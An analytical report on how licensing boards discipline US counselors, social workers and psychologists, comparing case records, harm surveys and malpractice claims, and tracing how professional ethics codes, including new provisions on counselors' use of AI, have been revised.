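Matching breaches to penalties requires reading individual cases. *Florida 491 Board Disciplinary Proceedings Annual Report* (Norton, Baxley and colleagues, 2025) summarises all 15 cases, involving 14 people, closed in the year to June 2024 by the board that licenses Florida's counselors, clinical social workers and family therapists. Where a therapist gave up their licence, the account of what happened often comes from an investigator's summary of allegations.

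| What the therapist did or allegedly did | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Had sex with a patient and altered the patient's records | Licence given up |
| Let an unlicensed spouse treat patients by telephone | Licence given up |
| Had an unlicensed employee treat a ten-year-old, and invited another patient to nude parties | Licence given up |
| Declined or dropped out of monitoring for impaired practitioners (two people) | Licences given up |
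| Reported therapy sessions that never took place | Registration revoked, $10,000 fine |
| Had already lost a licence in Wyoming | Licence revoked |
| Sent a child patient affectionate texts and gave the child money | Suspension, evaluation, $2,000 fine |
| Employed an unlicensed therapist | 60-day suspension, $1,000 fine |
| Made a custody recommendation after one joint session with a parent and the children | One year's supervised probation, $2,000 fine |
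| Asked to bite a patient's eyebrow, bit it, and kept poor records | Reprimand, $2,000 fine, courses |
| Kept inadequate records (two people) | Reprimands, fines of $1,000 and $2,000, courses |
| Received a reprimand in Ohio over a letter for an emotional support animal | Reprimand, $2,000 fine |

Seven of the 14 lost their licence or registration. The allegations against them involved sex, deception, unlicensed treatment, impairment or discipline elsewhere, and none of them lost it simply for clumsy or mistaken therapy. The people with poor records kept their licences, but on top of their fines the board charged them $3,000 and $6,000 in costs, several times the fine. One of them paid the same fine as the counselor who bit a patient, which resembles the pattern in Kentucky, where fines bore no relation to harm.

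Fourteen people in one state is a small sample, and outcomes varied within a category. Two Florida therapists were accused of employing someone unlicensed to see clients. One served a 60-day suspension, and the other, who also faced the nude-party allegations, gave up their licence.

Breaches of confidentiality can range even more widely. CNA and HPSO describe a counselor who saw a couple together and one partner alone. That partner confided plans to leave because of abuse, and the counselor repeated details in front of the abusive partner, including where the client had found temporary housing. The counselor surrendered their licence. Another counselor held sessions in busy public places during the pandemic, where strangers could overhear, and received a public reprimand. The insurers say some of their examples are composites or hypothetical, so these are better as illustrations than as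 evidence of what boards usually do.

Boards can discipline a counselor who breaks a bright-line rule by mistake. In another case, a counselor began exchanging sexual texts with a former client a little over two years after therapy ended, relying on a national code that required a two-year wait. The state required five years. The board suspended the counselor's licence for 180 days, followed by two years of probation.

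### How board members rank violations

For *Seriousness of Social Worker Violations and Importance to Discipline*, Kincaid, Brun and colleagues (2024) recruited 21 current or recent members of social work boards in 12 states through a newsletter. The members first ranked 12 violations from most to least serious.

Sexual boundary violations came first, with an average rank of 1.6. Breach of confidentiality (4.3), non-sexual boundary violations (4.35) and billing fraud (4.45) came next, close together. Impairment and inadequate care were in the middle, and poor records came ninth. Continuing education came last, at 11.35, and nobody ranked it higher than eighth. So boards cite counselors and social workers most often for the violation that these members consider least serious. Breach of confidentiality ranked second in seriousness but made up only 22 of the 999 violations in Ahia and Boccone's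 study.

The published results for inadequate care must contain an error, because the table lists ranks from sixth to twelfth but an average rank of 5.85. The range is identical to the one for poor records, so somebody probably copied it from there, but the average may be wrong too.

The members then read four case vignettes and rated each from 1 to 7 for seriousness and for how important it was to discipline the social worker. They also chose a sanction.

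| Vignette | Seriousness | Importance of discipline | Sanctions chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent personal calls and texts with a 21-year-old client, and attendance at the client's birthday party | 5.4 | 6.1 | 15 reprimand, 4 private caution, 2 suspension |
| False records of home visits to five clients | 5.6 | 5.7 | 11 reprimand, 3 suspension, 2 private caution, 2 revocation |
| Leaving a job without telling a support group | 2.6 | 2.5 | 16 private caution, 2 reprimand |
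| Missed appointments, and texting and possibly dozing in sessions, while caring for a dying parent | 5.1 | 4.4 | 14 reprimand, 6 private caution, 1 suspension |

Most members wanted a reprimand in every case except the support group. The only two votes for revocation were in the false records case, where the social worker had deceived the employer on purpose. Members rated the cases of the exhausted social worker and the birthday party almost equally serious, but thought discipline was much more important for the party, even though the exhausted social worker's clients had plainly received worse care.

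Kincaid and colleagues also asked whether a case would become more or less serious if the client reported no harm. In 70 of 77 answers, the members said it would make no difference. They appear to have been judging the social worker's conduct, regardless of its outcome. That could be a reasonable policy, since a therapist who ignores a boundary may harm the next client even if this one was fine. It also means a count of disciplinary cases is a poor guide to how much harm therapists do.

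Only about 5% of eligible members took part, and those who answered a half-hour unpaid survey may care more about ethics than their colleagues. The vignettes covered middling cases and left out the most serious ones, such as those involving sex, suicide or a badly chosen treatment.

### Do boards mainly police bright-line rules?

Perhaps boards punish whatever is easy to prove. Missed courses, lapsed licences, convictions and sex with a current client all break clear rules, while negligence, incompetence and substandard care require somebody to judge the therapy. Dual relationships fall in between, because a board can establish that the relationship existed, but whether it was likely to impair the therapist's judgement is often a matter of opinion.

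The table below sorts the reasons in the two most detailed counts this way. For psychologists, the bright-line group consists of sexual misconduct, crime, records and continuing education. For counselors, it also includes licence and credential problems, fraud, false statements, missing consent forms, unpaid student loans and disobeying the board. Each share is a percentage of all reasons, so each column should add up to 100%, apart from rounding.

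| Kind of reason | Psychologists | Counselors |
|---|---|---|
| Bright-line breaches | 22% | 64% |
| Judgements about care | 13% | 6% |
| Dual relationships | 6% (non-sexual) | 15% |
| Catch-all labels | 12% | 8% |
| Everything else | 46% | 8% |

The claim holds up well for counselors. Bright-line breaches outnumber judgements about care by about eleven to one, or about nine to one if Tennessee's cases of missing course hours are excluded. Boland-Prom's ranking suggests a similar pattern for social workers, since substandard care is not among the four leading reasons.

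For psychologists, the claim is much weaker. Bright-line breaches lead by less than two to one, and almost half of the reasons cannot be sorted. In recent years, negligence alone has been a more common reason than sexual misconduct. In California, gross negligence and repeated negligent acts make up 340 of the 1,934 violations Phillips counts, or 18%, though a single case can include both.

The share of discipline that is for poor care may be higher still when researchers read the files instead of counting labels. The Kentucky study, *Abuse of power in the disciplinary actions of a state psychology licensing board*, found allegations of incompetent or poor practice in 51.6% of its cases, physical or sexual abuse or other exploitation of clients in 24.2%, and records and administrative failures in 24.2%.

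In the Florida cases, the specific rule that came up most often, in five cases, requires therapists to meet the minimum standards of their peers. Although the rule concerns the quality of care, four of the five cases were the bitten eyebrow, the texts and money for a child, the nude parties, and a counselor who had dropped out of monitoring for impaired practitioners. A board can tell that biting a patient is wrong without a specialist's advice. Only the fifth case, the custody recommendation, turned on an ordinary professional question, which was how much a counselor should find out before advising a court.

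If other states use negligence in the same way, many of the cases under that label are as easy to judge as a bright-line breach. The national counts can't settle this because they record the label and not the act, but there is a plausible reason to expect it. In *The Licensing Racket* (2025), a book based on extensive interviews with board members and licence applicants, Allensworth argues that boards lack the resources to investigate serious cases even when they want to discipline someone. Such a board can check course certificates with little effort, and it can act against a therapist who bit a patient, but it will struggle much more to show that a year of polite, well-documented sessions made a client worse.

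## Harms to clients that rarely lead to discipline

Disciplinary records contain only the misconduct that somebody reported and a licensing board could prove. To estimate what the records leave out, researchers have asked clients whether therapy harmed them and surveyed therapists anonymously about their own conduct. These surveys suggest that boards hear about a small minority of sexual relationships between therapists and clients, and about very little of the harm that clients blame on ordinary therapy.

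### Clients who say therapy harmed them

The largest survey was part of an audit of state-funded therapy for anxiety and depression in England and Wales. In 2012, the auditors invited 76,950 adults who were in therapy, or had recently finished it, to fill in a questionnaire. Crawford and colleagues, who published the results in 2016, had interviewed people with bad experiences of therapy. These people distinguished between feeling upset for a while and being worse off for a long time, so the auditors asked about "lasting bad effects from the treatment".

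Of the 14,270 people who answered that question, 763 (5.3%) agreed that they had experienced such effects, and another 1,099 (7.7%) were not sure. The rate was 12% among Asian respondents and 10% among Black respondents, compared with 5% among white respondents.

Only about one in five people returned the questionnaire, so the true rate could be quite different. It would be about 1% if therapy had harmed none of the people who didn't respond, and above 5% if people who felt harmed were less willing to respond. Some respondents were also still in therapy and couldn't yet know how long the effects would last.

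*Negative effects of psychotherapy* (Strauss, Gawlytta and colleagues, 2021) drew on the general population instead, screening a random sample of 5,562 German adults and interviewing 244 who had been in therapy during the previous six years. Of those interviewed, 56.6% had experienced at least one unwanted effect that they blamed on the therapy. This is about ten times Crawford's figure because it includes brief and even expected effects. The most common effect was the return of unpleasant memories, which a therapist treating trauma may bring up on purpose.

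The interviewers also asked about therapists' conduct. About 41 people (16.8%) felt violated by something their therapist had said, 16 felt their therapist had forced them to do things they did not want to do, and 14 felt their therapist was making fun of them. Sexual assault, physical assault and a breach of confidentiality were each reported once. Hurtful remarks were about 14 times as common as these three breaches combined, which a board would find easiest to punish, but the ratio is very rough with so few cases.

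### Clients who get worse

Researchers can also compare clients' scores on symptom questionnaires before and after therapy. They usually say a client has deteriorated only if the score worsened by more than the questionnaire's likely error. By that test, Hansen and colleagues found that 8.2% of more than 6,000 American clients in ordinary care deteriorated, according to *The Effectiveness of Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Therapy (MBCT) in Real-World Healthcare Services*.

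*Could negative outcomes of psychotherapies be contributing to the lack* describes a newer and much larger evaluation, which covered 86,121 episodes of care by more than 3,000 private psychologists under Better Access, an Australian government scheme. Clients got worse in around 10–20% of episodes, depending on the questionnaire. The rate is high partly because the evaluators used a low threshold for deterioration, an effect size of 0.3. Clients with mild problems deteriorated most often, perhaps because they had more room to get worse.

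A figure of 5–10% appears throughout this literature, but its meaning varies. *No pain, no gain revisited* gives it as the share of adults in clinical trials who end up worse than they started. *The Difficult Task of Assessing and Interpreting Treatment Deterioration* gives it as the share who get worse among patients who fail to improve, which would be only about 2–4% of all patients.

None of these figures shows that therapy caused the deterioration. In *The effects of psychological treatments of depression in children and adolescents*, Cuijpers and colleagues pooled 38 trials and found that 6% of young people got worse with therapy, compared with 13% in the control groups. A reply, *One in five, not one in 17, youth patients deteriorate during psychotherapy*, used a different statistical method to count anyone whose depression had truly increased, however slightly, and estimated the rates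 at 19% with therapy and 36% without. The reply's rates are about three times as high, but in both analyses therapy roughly halves the risk of getting worse.

### Comparing harm with discipline

California's psychology board received 1,275 complaints in 2023/24 and imposed discipline 19 times. At Crawford's rate, about 360 clients would include 19 with lasting bad effects, and about 24,000 would include 1,275. Even at the minimum rate of 1%, 1,900 clients would include 19. California's psychologists must treat far more people than that, so nearly all the clients who believe therapy harmed them never see their psychologist disciplined.

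A client can become more anxious under a competent therapist who has broken no rule. *Mostly harmless?* distinguishes the adverse effects of correctly applied therapy from the effects of incorrect treatment, malpractice and boundary violations. The surveys don't show how many of the harmed clients had a bad therapist, so nobody can use them to work out how many cases the boards should have had or to conclude that the board is missing thousands of offenders.

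### Sexual contact

This difficulty doesn't arise with sexual contact, because any sex with a current client is a breach. *Sex Between Therapists and Clients* (Pope, 2001) collects eight national surveys in which American therapists reported anonymously whether they had done so.

| Published | Profession | Men reporting sex with clients | Women reporting sex with clients | Return rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
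| 1977 | Psychologists | 12.1% | 2.6% | 70% |
| 1979 | Psychologists | 12.0% | 3.0% | 48% |
| 1986 | Psychologists | 9.4% | 2.5% | 58.5% |
| 1986 | Psychiatrists | 7.1% | 3.1% | 26% |
| 1987 | Psychologists | 3.6% | 0.4% | 46% |
| 1988 | Psychologists | 3.5% | 2.3% | 39.5% |
| 1989 | Psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers | 0.9% | 0.2% | 56.5% |
| 1994 | Social workers | 3.6% | 0.5% | 45.3% |

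The pooled surveys cover 5,148 therapists, 4.4% of whom reported sex with at least one client. The rate fell by about 10% a year, and Pope found no significant difference between the professions after accounting for the year. Fewer therapists may have been having sex with clients, but they may also have become more reluctant to admit it, even anonymously, as some states made it a crime.

A more recent survey, *Psychotherapists’ attitudes to intimate and informal behaviour towards clients* (2020), received replies from 786 therapists in Flanders, 39.8% of those contacted. About 3% reported having had a sexual relationship with a client, according to a summary of the Flemish research in AIPC's *Counselling and intimate relationships with clients*.

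Clients' answers suggest a similar rate. Clemens, Brähler and Fegert (2021), in *#patientstoo*, asked a representative sample of 2,503 people in Germany whether they had ever had sexual contact, including groping, with a health professional who was treating them. Of the 36 who named the person's profession, seven said it was a psychotherapist. About 7–10% of Germans have ever had psychotherapy, which would be about 175 to 250 people in a sample of that size. That means roughly 3–4% of therapy clients had sexual contact with their therapist, though with only seven cases, the real figure could easily be half or double that.

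The best evidence on complaints is old. *Prior Therapist-Patient Sexual Involvement Among Patients Seen by Psychologists* (Pope and Vetter, 1991) surveyed 647 American psychologists, half of whom had treated at least one patient who had been sexually involved with an earlier therapist. The psychologists described 958 such patients and believed the involvement had harmed 90% of them. They reported that 14% had attempted suicide and that only 12% had filed any formal complaint, whether with a licensing board, a court or an ethics committee.

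The psychologists relied on memory, and two of them may have described the same patient. The 12% is probably too high for clients in general, because these patients had all found a new therapist, who could tell them how to complain. Reporting may also have changed since. Still, if the figure is roughly right, boards could have learned of no more than about one case in eight from the clients themselves. The psychologists judged only 42 of 1,000 allegations to be false, too few to explain the gap between cases and complaints.

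Boards' totals are consistent with heavy under-reporting. *Licensing Disciplinary Actions for Psychologists Who Have Been Sexually Involved* found that one large state disciplined 22 psychologists in 28 months for sex with a client, fewer than ten a year. The ASPPB has counted 1,069 disciplinary actions for sexual misconduct since 1974. If 4.4% of psychologists have had sex with a client, those actions would account for the offenders among about 24,000 psychologists, which must be a small fraction of all who have practised in the United States in that time.

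### Why the harm does not become a case

A harm usually becomes a disciplinary case only if the client recognises that something went wrong, decides to complain, and provides evidence the board can use. Researchers have documented some of the obstacles to these steps, mostly in cases of sexual misconduct, but other obstacles are reasonable guesses.

Clients often know little about the treatment they are getting. In Crawford's survey, 1,982 people, or about 14%, were unsure what type of therapy they had received, and 8% of them reported lasting bad effects, compared with 5% of everyone else. Nearly a fifth of the clients whom Strauss and colleagues interviewed had trouble understanding the treatment or the therapist. This suggests that many clients could not tell whether a therapist was doing the therapy properly, but neither study tested this. Pope and Vetter cite a 1984 study that found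 some clients did not know that sex with a therapist was prohibited.

According to *The Difficult Task of Assessing and Interpreting Treatment Deterioration*, research by Lambert and colleagues suggests that therapists are less likely than their patients to recognise that a treatment has failed.

Psychotherapy also leaves little evidence apart from the therapist's notes and the client's memory, and many complainants do not cooperate with investigations. Nobody seems to have measured how many cases fail for lack of a recording, but a written record mattered in one claim against a counselor insured through CNA and HPSO. A client texted the counselor that she wanted to die. The counselor, who was at a social event and had received similar messages before, did not reply, and the client died by suicide that day. Experts criticised the counselor for not calling the police, and the claim cost more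 than $200,000. If the client had said the same thing aloud in a session, her family might never have known.

Causation is an obstacle mainly in court, since a board can discipline a therapist for substandard care that hurt nobody. But clients also consider what caused their problems before deciding whether to complain. *Few negative effects of psychotherapy in a psychiatric day hospital* reports that 19% of the former patients surveyed said they had got worse, and 60% of those blamed only circumstances other than their treatment. They may well have been right. A trial can compare patients with a control group, but someone who becomes more depressed during a divorce cannot find out what would have happened with another therapist or with none.

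Shame and loyalty are well documented in sexual cases. Pope describes clients who feel guilty about what the therapist did, and others who want both to report and to protect the therapist. Some therapists persuade clients that the therapist's career depends on secrecy. In the survey by Clemens and colleagues, more than half of the adults who had had sexual contact with a health professional described it as consensual. This might also explain why only one of the 244 German therapy clients reported sexual assault, since people who regard the contact as a relationship would probably not call it assault.

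Other clients want to complain but are discouraged. Pope and Vetter cite studies in which clients could not find the right agency, expected it to do nothing, or had a new therapist who was reluctant to expose a colleague.

There is less evidence on shame among clients who received ordinary bad therapy. *First do no harm* cites a synthesis of clients' accounts in which therapists' behaviour, combined with their greater power, left clients feeling silenced. Clients may therefore keep quiet about poor care for some of the same reasons, but the synthesis does not show how many do.

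### What insurers pay for

Malpractice insurers keep a separate record of harm. CNA and HPSO analysed malpractice claims against counselors that they closed between 2018 and 2023 with a payment to the client. They do not give the number of claims, but their percentages fit a total of 128. The table shows the five most common allegations.

| Allegation | Share of paid claims | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
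| Sexual or romantic relationship | 38.2% | $111,592 |
| Breach of ethical responsibilities in supervision and training | 10.9% | $131,364 |
| Non-sexual relationship outside therapy | 6.3% | $88,252 |
| Failure to diagnose properly | 6.3% | $456,536 |
| Inaccurate reports to courts and other third parties | 6.3% | $171,451 |

Sex is the leading allegation here too, as it was in the previous edition, HPSO's *Counselor Liability Claim Report*, where it accounted for 43.9%. Failures of care appear somewhat more often than in the boards' records. Allegations about diagnosis and reports to third parties together make up about an eighth of paid claims, whereas judgements about care made up 6% of the reasons boards gave for disciplining counselors. The categories differ, so the real gap could be smaller or larger.

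The difference is much clearer in the costs. Claims about evaluation and assessment, which include diagnosis, were 9.4% of the total but accounted for about 27% of the money. The sexual cases cost roughly the same amount, although there were four times as many of them. In most of the diagnosis claims, a counselor had missed a mental disorder or a risk of suicide. In the worst example, a counselor cleared a client to return to work after two sessions, although the client had recently threatened to harm his spouse and had weapons at home. The client shot his spouse and himself the following week. The insurers contributed more than $950,000 to the settlement.

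These costs are a poor guide to how much clients suffered. The policies typically pay up to $1 million per claim but only $25,000 for sexual misconduct, which lowers the total for sexual misconduct claims. One or two huge settlements can easily distort the figure for assessment, which is based on only a dozen or so claims. CNA and HPSO also sell insurance to counselors, so they have a commercial interest in helping them avoid claims. Their data leave out claims they defeated, as well as clients who were harmed but never sued.

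Even so, the examples suggest that poor care gets noticed when the injury is obvious. In the most expensive ones, somebody died or a child suffered serious abuse, and lawyers could work backwards from the injury to what the counselor had missed. A client who becomes slowly more depressed over two years of useless therapy has a much weaker claim, and may not think of it as a claim.

### Whether quality is the boards' job

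A good defence of the boards is that they exist to remove dangerous practitioners, while training, supervision and employers should take care of quality. Most clients who get worse probably have a therapist who has done nothing punishable, and a board that treated every bad outcome as a possible offence would give therapists a reason to avoid suicidal clients. Telling therapists when a client is doing badly may work better than punishment, and Crawford and colleagues cite some evidence that it can prevent bad outcomes.

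But the reply assumes that someone else is looking after quality. In *Clinicians' Perspectives on Negative Effects of Psychological Treatments*, 75% of 74 clinicians said they had seen therapy have negative effects, but only 11% had received any information about them in their basic training. The sample is small, but it suggests that basic training often omits the subject.

Supervision can fail as well. Between CNA and HPSO's last two reports, claims about supervision, training and teaching rose from 13% to 18% of the malpractice claims they paid. In one case, an intern accepted large donations from a client for a programme that the supervisor owned. The supervisor had been signing off the intern's notes without discussing the client's progress, and didn't know about the donations until the client demanded the money back. The claim cost more than $600,000.

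Employers can do more than boards to improve care, because they can watch a therapist's results and step in before a client complains. But many therapists have no employer. About 41% of the paid malpractice claims came from individual practices, where there may be nobody checking the work between licence renewals. For their clients, the board may be the only outside body that could act without a lawsuit, and it usually won't know that anything is wrong.

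The reply does not apply to sexual misconduct. Therapists who have sex with clients are the kind of dangerous practitioners boards are supposed to remove, yet most of the affected clients in Pope and Vetter's survey never made a formal complaint.

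## How ethics codes are revised

Professional associations write many of the rules that licensing boards enforce against therapists. In a few revisions, associations seem to have tightened their codes where complaints showed that therapists were hurting clients. More often, they have rewritten a rule because of a lawsuit, a scandal or a new technology.

### From critical incidents to a ban on sex

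The APA published its first code in 1953. To write it, a committee asked the association's roughly 7,500 members to describe situations in which they had faced an ethical decision. Members sent in more than 1,000 of these "critical incidents". The committee sorted them into themes and wrote principles to fit, and the finished document ran to 170 pages.

This method tied the code to real practice, but psychologists supplied the incidents. A psychologist might write in about whether to tell parents what their teenager had said in a session, while a client who had spent two years in useless therapy had no way to contribute.

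The APA's early ethics code did not mention sex with clients. Anyone who accused a psychologist of it had to rely on general rules about clients' welfare and conflicting relationships. In 1977 the APA added an explicit statement that sexual intimacies with clients are unethical.

Pressure for a change had built up by then. The clinical psychologist Rachel Hare-Mustin and others had been calling for one, and in 1975 a New York patient, Julie Roy, won a malpractice case against a psychiatrist who had presented sex as part of the treatment. The first national survey of psychologists on the subject appeared in the same year as the ban.

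Discipline followed the ban, but the ASPPB's count of sexual misconduct cases starts only three years before it. Most of those cases therefore came after the ban and cannot have prompted it.

### The two-year rule

The 1977 wording did not cover former clients. A psychologist could end therapy, start an affair days later, and argue that the other person was no longer a client. Ethics committees and boards heard versions of this defence during the 1980s, so the rule that addressed relationships with former clients is probably the best example of a revision prompted by complaints.

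Psychologists disagreed about how long the ban on sex with former clients should last, and some wanted it to be permanent. In 1992 the APA settled on the present two years, which looks like a compromise, since other associations have chosen differently. The American Counseling Association moved from two years to five in 2005. Its 2026 draft keeps the five-year ban and also covers online relationships and former clients' partners and relatives.

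It is hard to say how much discipline followed, because the ASPPB's published totals combine sexual misconduct involving current and former clients.

### Psychologists in interrogations

Standard 1.02 of the APA's code concerns what a psychologist should do when the law conflicts with the code. The APA has changed it twice.

| Version | If the code conflicts with the law |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Psychologists make known their commitment to the code and try to resolve the conflict responsibly |
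| 2002 | The same, but "law" now includes regulations and other governing legal authority, and psychologists may obey it if they cannot resolve the conflict |
| 2010 | The APA removed the permission to obey, and added that nobody may use the standard to justify violating human rights |

The APA later hired a law firm to find out whether it had colluded with the US government to support torture. In *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture*, Hoffman, Carter and colleagues (2015) traced the 2002 wording to the revision task force's wish to protect colleagues from liability, rather than to collusion. Psychologists, including the task force's 14 members, believed that boards, patients and others were using the code against them.

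Therapists who received a subpoena for a client's records, often in a custody case, had to break confidentiality or risk contempt of court. Military and prison psychologists faced a similar choice when a superior ordered them to hand over records, and refusing could mean a court martial. The task force proposed its solution in October 2000, eleven months before the September 11 attacks, so the war on terror cannot have prompted it. Complaints and lawsuits therefore shaped the 2002 code, but they led the APA to protect psychologists rather than clients.

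The permission became notorious when it emerged that psychologists had helped to design and carry out abusive interrogations of detainees. Critics compared it to the "Nuremberg defense", the plea of Nazi defendants that they had only followed orders. Hoffman and colleagues found that the task force had discussed this defence about a neighbouring standard on employers' demands, but nobody seems to have raised it about Standard 1.02.

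Loose wording elsewhere in the code also helped justify psychologists' involvement in CIA interrogations. In 2003 the psychologist Melvin Gravitz wrote an opinion for the agency on whether psychologists could ethically take part. Gravitz cited Standard 1.02 and a standard that lets psychologists offer mental health care outside their competence in an emergency. Gravitz stretched the second standard to cover national security emergencies. The opinion ended with a reminder that psychologists have obligations to groups "such as the Nation". It satisfied the head of the CIA's Counterterrorism Center that James Mitchell, a psychologist who has described taking part in waterboarding, could continue.

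The APA received complaints, but its ethics office barely investigated them. According to Hoffman and colleagues, the office normally read what the two sides sent in and interviewed nobody, although its rules allowed it to do more. When a complaint about James Mitchell arrived in 2005, staff found three members with that name and did not check whether any of them was the right one. One of them was, and he resigned from the APA nine months later with the complaint still pending.

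Another complaint alleged that John Leso, an army psychologist, had set up interrogation procedures at Guantánamo and presided over abusive sessions. The office kept the complaint open for six years as a "preliminary investigation" and then closed it, saying that nobody could prove the allegations. After people questioned the decision, the APA's board of directors released a statement about the case, a step the APA (2014) called unusual.

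The ethics office also used the code's vagueness as a reason not to act. In the case of Larry James, an army colonel, the investigator doubted that the 2002 code had made it clear to psychologists that they were forbidden to help disorient a detainee. Meanwhile, the APA's ethics director was publicly describing its rules as strict.

State licensing boards did no more, dismissing complaints against Mitchell, Leso, James and a fourth psychologist, Diane Zierhoffer (Popowski, 2015, *Beyond the APA*). *Hoffman Report's flaws should be acknowledged* (Harvey, 2020) counts these outcomes against the critics, arguing that they spent a decade accusing military psychologists without getting a single accusation upheld. That argument would carry more weight if the bodies hearing the complaints had investigated them properly, since an office that interviews nobody is unlikely to uphold a complaint.

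The 2010 amendment followed a scandal, but no one was later disciplined for the conduct behind it. The new wording could hardly have been applied to that conduct, because most of it predated the amendment by several years. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that APA officials had obstructed earlier attempts to amend the standard while secretly cooperating with the Defense Department to keep the association's policies in line with what the department wanted.

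After the report came out, the APA's governing council voted to bar psychologists from national security interrogations. The APA (2015) acknowledged that this resolution was unenforceable because it did not amend the code, and the council asked the ethics committee to look for a way to make it binding. The following year, the APA added a prohibition on torture to Standard 3.04, the rule on avoiding harm.

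### Referring clients over personal values

The ACA's 2005 code required counselors to avoid or end a counseling relationship if they decided they could not help the client. It did not specify whether a moral objection to the client counted as an inability to help.

In 2009 Julea Ward, a counseling student at Eastern Michigan University, asked on religious grounds to refer a client who had previously sought help with a same-sex relationship. The university expelled Ward for breaching the American Counseling Association's ethics code, and Ward sued. A trial court sided with the university, but in 2012 a federal appeals court sent the case back for trial, partly because it read the code as allowing some referrals based on values. The appeals court said a jury could reasonably conclude that the university had used the code as a pretext. The university settled that December.

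The ACA's 2014 code added an explicit ban on referring clients "based solely on the counselor's personally held values, attitudes, beliefs, and behaviors". The timing suggests that the Ward case was at least part of the reason, although the ACA had probably also become stricter about discrimination. The case began as a dispute between a student and a university rather than with a client's complaint, and it mattered to the ACA because a court had found the earlier rule unclear.

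No one knows how often boards have disciplined counselors under the new rule, because the main counts of counselors' violations stop in 2013 and 2014. The rule would be hard to enforce anyway, because the same code tells counselors not to take on clients they lack the competence to help, and a counselor with a moral objection can describe it as a lack of training. Tennessee went further in 2016 and passed a law allowing counselors to turn away clients whose goals conflict with the counselor's sincerely held principles, provided they arrange a referral.

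The ACA's 2026 draft keeps the rule almost unchanged, but adds that counselors at risk of imposing their values should seek supervision as well as training.

### Technology and AI

Technology is the most openly acknowledged cause of revisions. The National Association of Social Workers (NASW) revised its code in 2017 specifically to deal with it. A task force began work in September 2015 and spent a year reviewing other professions' standards, the research literature and model rules for regulators (NASW, 2017). NASW later named AI as a strong candidate to prompt the next revision, and said that members control the timing through their Delegate Assembly.

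The ACA is revising its 2014 code for similar reasons. An ACA group on AI had pointed out in *Further Recommendations* that the code did not mention AI, and urged that the next one should. The National Board for Certified Counselors (NBCC) interviewed the ACA's Lynn Linde about the process for *Understanding the Upcoming Changes to the ACA Code of Ethics* (2026). A committee spent 2023 and 2024 comparing the code with those of similar organisations, analysing feedback and looking for gaps, such as AI and plagiarism. Neither NBCC's list of what the committee studied nor NASW's account of its own earlier revision mentions complaint data, though some of the feedback the ACA committee analysed may have come from people who handle complaints.

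The ACA's draft covers AI in several places, and defines it broadly enough to include language models and "automation".

| Subject | What the ACA's 2026 draft requires of counselors |
|---|---|
| Consent | Tell clients when they are using AI, obtain consent, and offer an alternative to clients who refuse |
| Note-taking | Check that the notes are accurate, and do not drop a client who refuses AI note-taking |
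| Video sessions | Check whether AI settings are active, and turn them off if the client asks |
| Diagnosis | Use AI only as a supplement to their own judgement, and verify what it produces |
| Replacement | Technology "should not replace counseling services" |

Most of these provisions, which the ACA placed in a section on telehealth and technology, would be fairly easy to enforce. A board can establish whether a counselor asked for consent or dropped a client, but it would need an expert to judge whether a counselor relied too heavily on an AI diagnosis. All of the provisions bind only counselors, so they do not cover a person who talks to a chatbot without a counselor.

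The ACA plans to put the detail on AI into separate guidelines, which Linde told NBCC it could change "nimbly". That makes sense because AI changes faster than a code can. But a state that has written the ACA's code into law would not automatically adopt the guidelines, so a counselor might break them without breaking any rule the state's board can enforce.

The PCA, a counseling association, complained in *Provide your Feedback on the New Ethics Code by 4/24!* (2026) that only 80 people had engaged with the ACA's draft ethics code by the time of the ACA's conference. After comments closed, the ACA (2026) withdrew the draft from public view and promised a final version for fall 2026.

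Social workers are also revising their code. NASW's assembly was due to vote on amendments on 18 November 2026, according to NASW's *Current and Future Actions*. The revision group recommended supplementary guidance on AI, as the ACA had. NASW linked the recommendation to a survey of 1,179 social workers, many of whom wanted clearer guidance, training and regulation. NASW has since set up a national task force on AI.

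The California Association of Marriage and Family Therapists (CAMFT) drafted AI provisions for the ethics code itself. CAMFT's *Proposed Ethics AI Code* invited members' comments, which the ethics committee planned to consider in August 2025 before sending the changes to the board.

The APA's revision has been much slower. Jull-Patterson (2022), in *Revisions to our Ethics Code*, quotes the task force's instructions to create a "transformational" code. The task force published APA's *Initial Draft Principles* (2020) in the summer of that year, and a full draft went out for comment more than four years later. According to the Society of Addiction Psychology (2025), 66 groups responded. The task force expected to finish reviewing the comments in late 2025 or early 2026 and then publish another draft for comment. In August 2026 the APA was still presenting the revision to its members as unfinished.

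Some of those groups were well organised. The National Academy of Neuropsychology's *APA Ethics Code Revision March 2025* (2025) gave neuropsychologists a ready-made comment to paste into the APA's form, already cut to the 3,000-character limit. The comment was in favour of stronger protection for psychological tests, which lose their value if people can see the questions in advance. This concern is legitimate, and the public has an interest in it too. But former clients have no comparable organisation to write a comment for them, and the Society of Addiction Psychology describes the comments as reflecting the views of psychologists in various kinds of work.

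### Associations that no longer hear most complaints

An association that investigates complaints can see where its ethics code fails. The APA largely stopped investigating them in 2018. If a state board can act against a psychologist, the APA now reviews the case only after the board has made a significant finding.

The change is sensible in some ways, since boards have stronger powers to investigate and punish, and after the Hoffman report it would have been hard to argue that the old system protected the public. But Pope points out an awkward consequence for Standard 1.02. If a psychologist breaks the code by following a law or an official order, the complaint now goes to a government body, which has to judge whether the government's own rules were at fault.

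Georgia's version of the APA standards, which Justia reproduces, still requires psychologists to cooperate with APA ethics investigations. The APA now rarely opens these investigations, but the state could in theory discipline a psychologist for ignoring one.

Outsiders cannot easily determine how many members the APA expelled while it still routinely heard complaints, because only current members can see its notice of members who were expelled or who resigned while under investigation.

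*Ethics in the practice of psychiatry* reports that the American Psychiatric Association, a separate body for physicians, received 82 charges of unethical conduct between 1950 and 1973, found 12 members unethical and expelled six. Between 1972 and 1983 it dealt with 382 accused members and found against 86. The proportion rose from 15% to 23%, which is far higher than the share of complaints that end in discipline at California's psychology board. The comparison is loose because the association may have counted only charges that had already passed some screening.

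The psychiatrists have since moved in the same direction as the psychologists. *Ethics Committees Reimagined* describes a gradual shift from judging complaints to teaching members how to think through dilemmas before they act. The AAMFT, however, still enforces its own code, and the ACA (2014) described its standards as the basis for handling complaints against members.

### Which causes the evidence supports

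The table sorts the main revisions by what seems to have prompted them.

| Revision | Main cause | Link to complaints | Discipline afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| APA, 1977: no sex with clients | Changed values, research and litigation | Weak | Yes, over 1,000 actions for sexual misconduct since 1974 |
| APA, 1992: two-year rule | Disputed cases involving former clients | Probably strong | Not counted separately |
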